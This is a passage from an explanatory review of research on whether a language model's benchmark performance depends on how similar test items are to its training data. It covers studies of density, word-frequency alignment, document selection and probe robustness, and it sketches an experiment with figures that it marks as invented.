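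To study ordinary variation, they used Pythia-6.9B and the Pile. Among 10,000 passages from the Pile, those with denser neighbourhoods had lower perplexity. For the MMLU questions, density had no reliable relation to perplexity, but questions farther from their ten nearest passages had higher perplexity. The model also gave the correct answers slightly higher probability when the question had closer or denser neighbours. For 10,000 questions from another collection, OpenOrca, density predicted the perplexity of the questions but not of the answers.

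### Why the two studies may differ

Yauney and colleagues concluded that similarity to the training data was not enough to explain performance, while Kirchenbauer and colleagues concluded that simple density measures could predict performance on individual test items. Several differences in study design could explain the disagreement.

The most important difference between the two studies is probably the source of the variation in distance. The clearest results in *LMD3* came from planting copies of test questions in the training data, which changes a question's neighbourhood far more than the neighbourhoods of two benchmark questions usually differ. Both studies found weak or inconsistent relations between distance and performance in unaltered pretraining data, so their results disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

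The studies also measured different outcomes. For the pretraining data, Kirchenbauer and colleagues used perplexity, which can reflect a small change in the probability of the right answer, whereas accuracy changes only when the model switches to another answer. Their sample was also much larger, with thousands of questions instead of up to 100 per task, so they could detect effects too small to matter to someone reading a benchmark score.

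The units of text differed too. Kirchenbauer and colleagues split the Pile into chunks of 50 words, while Yauney and colleagues compared each example with documents, where unrelated text can hide a close match. *LMD3* points to this difference but doesn't test whether it matters. One way to find out would be to measure each question's distance from both chunks and documents, then relate each distance to both accuracy and perplexity.

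### One benchmark, several training corpora

Difficulty stays the same if researchers keep the benchmark fixed and vary the training corpus. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, did this by training models from scratch on four web corpora. The models had 400 million, 1.33 billion or 3.36 billion parameters. For each corpus and benchmark, the researchers computed the unigram cross-entropy,

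−Σ *Q*(*w*) log₂ *P*(*w*),

where *Q*(*w*) is the share of the benchmark's words that are *w* and *P*(*w*) is the same share in the corpus. A lower value means that the corpus uses the benchmark's words more often.

In an invented example, half the words in a benchmark are "parrot" and half are "house". If "parrot" makes up 1/8 of one corpus and "house" makes up 1/2, the cross-entropy is ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2 bits. If "parrot" makes up only 1/32 of a second corpus and "house" still makes up 1/2, the cross-entropy is 3 bits, so the second corpus matches the benchmark less closely.

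Kim and colleagues found that corpora with lower cross-entropy gave higher accuracy on all ten benchmarks they tested. For the largest model, they plotted three corpora and eight benchmarks, and the corpora's rankings by cross-entropy and accuracy matched on every benchmark. Three corpora can be ranked in only six ways, so one match could easily be luck. Eight matches are more convincing, though benchmarks that share vocabulary are not independent tests. The corpora also differ in quality and genre, so the researchers call this result associational.

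They therefore changed the alignment within a single corpus. They removed the documents that most increased the cross-entropy with seven target benchmarks, then trained new models on 70 billion tokens from the rest. The table shows the results for a 1.34-billion-parameter model and the FineWeb-Edu corpus. DSIR is an earlier method that selects documents by their short word sequences.

| Documents kept | Cross-entropy with the targets (bits) | Accuracy on seven targets (%) | Accuracy on four other benchmarks (%) |
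|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 11.32 | 59.1 | 42.6 |
| Chosen by DSIR | 11.20 | 60.2 | 41.1 |
| Best-aligned 20% | 10.93 | 61.9 | 43.4 |

They also kept 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% of the documents in another corpus, DCLM. Accuracy on the targets rose with each cut, by about 14 points per bit, but accuracy on the other four benchmarks showed no such trend. If the filter had simply kept better documents, those scores should have risen too.

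This is good evidence that choosing documents for their alignment with a benchmark can raise a model's score on it. It doesn't show that word frequencies alone caused the gain, because the filter probably also changed the topics and style of the documents. The filter might also have kept copies of test questions. To check, Kim and colleagues removed documents that shared 13-word runs with the benchmarks and repeated the selection on DCLM. The gain over a random sample fell from 4.13 to 3.40 points. Paraphrased test questions would pass the overlap check, so they could account for some of the remaining gain.

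A measure can predict which corpus is better for one benchmark without predicting which of two benchmarks is harder. This may explain why the results seem to conflict with the weak correlations that Yauney and colleagues found for token and word-pair distributions. Their BIG-bench comparison held the corpus fixed and varied the task, so difficulty could vary too.

This measure has limited use for the 200 puzzles. It describes a whole benchmark, ignores word order, and failed to rank the corpora correctly on benchmarks of arithmetic and grammar. The experiments mostly used base models that chose the most probable of several given answers, so they don't show whether the relation holds after post-training or for models that write out their reasoning.

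### Making the test items less familiar

Haller and colleagues altered the test items rather than the training data, to find out whether a model still represents a statement as true or false when its wording becomes unusual. They tested ten models on four datasets, altering the statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, reordering their clauses, or translating them into French and Spanish.

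They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate true statements from false ones. They trained and tested each probe on the same kind of altered text, so a lower score can't be due simply to a lack of typos in the probe's training data. As another method, they asked the model directly whether each statement was correct. For Llama 3.1 8B on simple true-or-false statements, all the methods started with an AUC of at least 0.96, close to perfect separation. The AUC tended to fall as the average perplexity of the altered statements rose.

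Most of the models had been trained on private data, so Haller and colleagues used perplexity as a stand-in for distance. They justified this by citing the correlation of −0.69 between perplexity and their count score for six-word runs. For OLMo 7B Instruct, whose training data is public, AUC also fell as the count score fell, so the two measures led to the same conclusion for this model and dataset.

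The correlation is computed from only 12 dataset versions, so its 95% interval is wide, from about −0.9 to −0.2 by a standard approximation. Even that interval is too narrow if some versions differ only in how heavily they apply the same typo or punctuation change.

Translation is an important exception. It noticeably lowered Llama 3.1 8B's AUC without measurably raising perplexity. Perplexity may not have risen because a model that has learned French can predict ordinary French well, even if it learned a particular fact only in English.

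### Are the altered statements also harder?

Haller and colleagues infer that models' knowledge depends on superficial resemblance to their training data. Their results fit this explanation, but the alterations also changed how hard the statements were to understand. Five random typos can make a short sentence difficult even for a reader who knows the fact well. A typo in a date could even make a true statement false without changing its label. Machine translation can also introduce mistakes.

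The decline also varied by model. On MMLU, the slope for the non-linear probe was −5.30 (standard error 1.54) for Llama 3.1 70B but +0.29 (standard error 0.29) for Gemma-3 4B. The Gemma result gives no evidence of a decline.

A comparison of MMLU subjects also complicates the explanation. The table shows six of the 57 subjects, with accuracy and perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B. A higher count score means more of the wording is common in a public corpus, which is not the one Llama was trained on. A more negative slope means the probe's AUC fell faster as alterations raised perplexity.

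| Subject | Average length | Perplexity | Count score | Accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 23.5 | 10.1 | 12.7 | 42% | −0.51 |
| Marketing | 27.3 | 15.4 | 6.2 | 90% | −0.79 |
| World religions | 15.1 | 15.8 | 4.9 | 84% | −0.70 |
| Electrical engineering | 18.6 | 19.3 | 4.3 | 66% | −0.20 |
| High school US history | 215.0 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 84% | −1.80 |
| Professional medicine | 110.8 | 5.0 | 10.2 | 79% | −2.25 |

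Common wording didn't guarantee a high score, as the results for global facts show. Subjects with low perplexity weren't necessarily more robust either, which leads Haller and colleagues to suggest that more training text may do little for robustness. Question length could also explain this, because history and medicine questions are long. Longer questions tend to have lower perplexity, and accuracy may also fall more on them when every sentence is altered.

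Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) also altered the wording of test items in *Lexical Popularity*, and conclude that models depend on lexical overlap with their training data, though less for tasks that require formal knowledge of language. The best way to separate this dependence from difficulty is to also give the altered items to people. For the logic puzzles, the group could replace "parrot" and "baker" with rarer but equally readable words, use a solver to check that the logic is unchanged, and compare how much the model's score and people's scores drop.

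### Changing the training data

Changing the training data tests for cause more directly, because the test items stay the same. If a model trained with nearby texts solves an item more often than an otherwise identical model trained without them, the item's difficulty can't explain the gap.

The group could try this with a small open model. It would split the 200 puzzles at random into halves A and B, then write 20 related puzzles for each original, with the same subject and kinds of clue but different solutions. One copy of the model would train on the puzzles related to half A, and another on those related to half B. The results might look like this, though all the figures are invented.

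| Puzzles | Solved after training on A's relatives | Solved after training on B's relatives | Gain from own relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A | 68% | 60% | 8 points |
| Half B | 59% | 66% | 7 points |

The average gain is 7.5 points. Each half of the test set gains from the texts related to it, so the result can't be due to one half being easier or one copy of the model being better overall. The group should repeat the training with different random seeds and check that the added texts reduced the measured distances. Without the distance check, it would learn that the texts helped but not whether its distance measure can detect such help.

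The size of the effect would depend on how much text is added relative to the rest of the training data. Twenty texts similar to each puzzle could matter much more in a short fine-tuning run than among trillions of pretraining tokens. They might also do nothing, since fine-tuning Olmo 3 on similar texts that weren't duplicates produced no clear gain.

Researchers can also remove nearby texts from the training data, though the result may be hard to interpret. Kirchenbauer and colleagues grouped their practice questions for MMLU by subject and trained models with one group left out at a time. Density around the matching test questions fell as expected, but accuracy changed little and in no consistent direction. Removing the mathematics questions seemed to affect biology more than they expected. They had assigned the subjects automatically, and each group held only about 2% to 4% of the questions,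 so the remaining data may have covered much of the same material.

Yauney and colleagues proposed a larger version of this test, pretraining models on corpora built to be more or less similar to particular tasks. Kim and colleagues' document selection comes close to this for word frequencies. For an equivalent test of nearest-neighbour distance, researchers would choose pretraining documents by their embedding distance from a random half of the test items, keep the amount of training fixed, and check whether accuracy rose more on that half than on the other.
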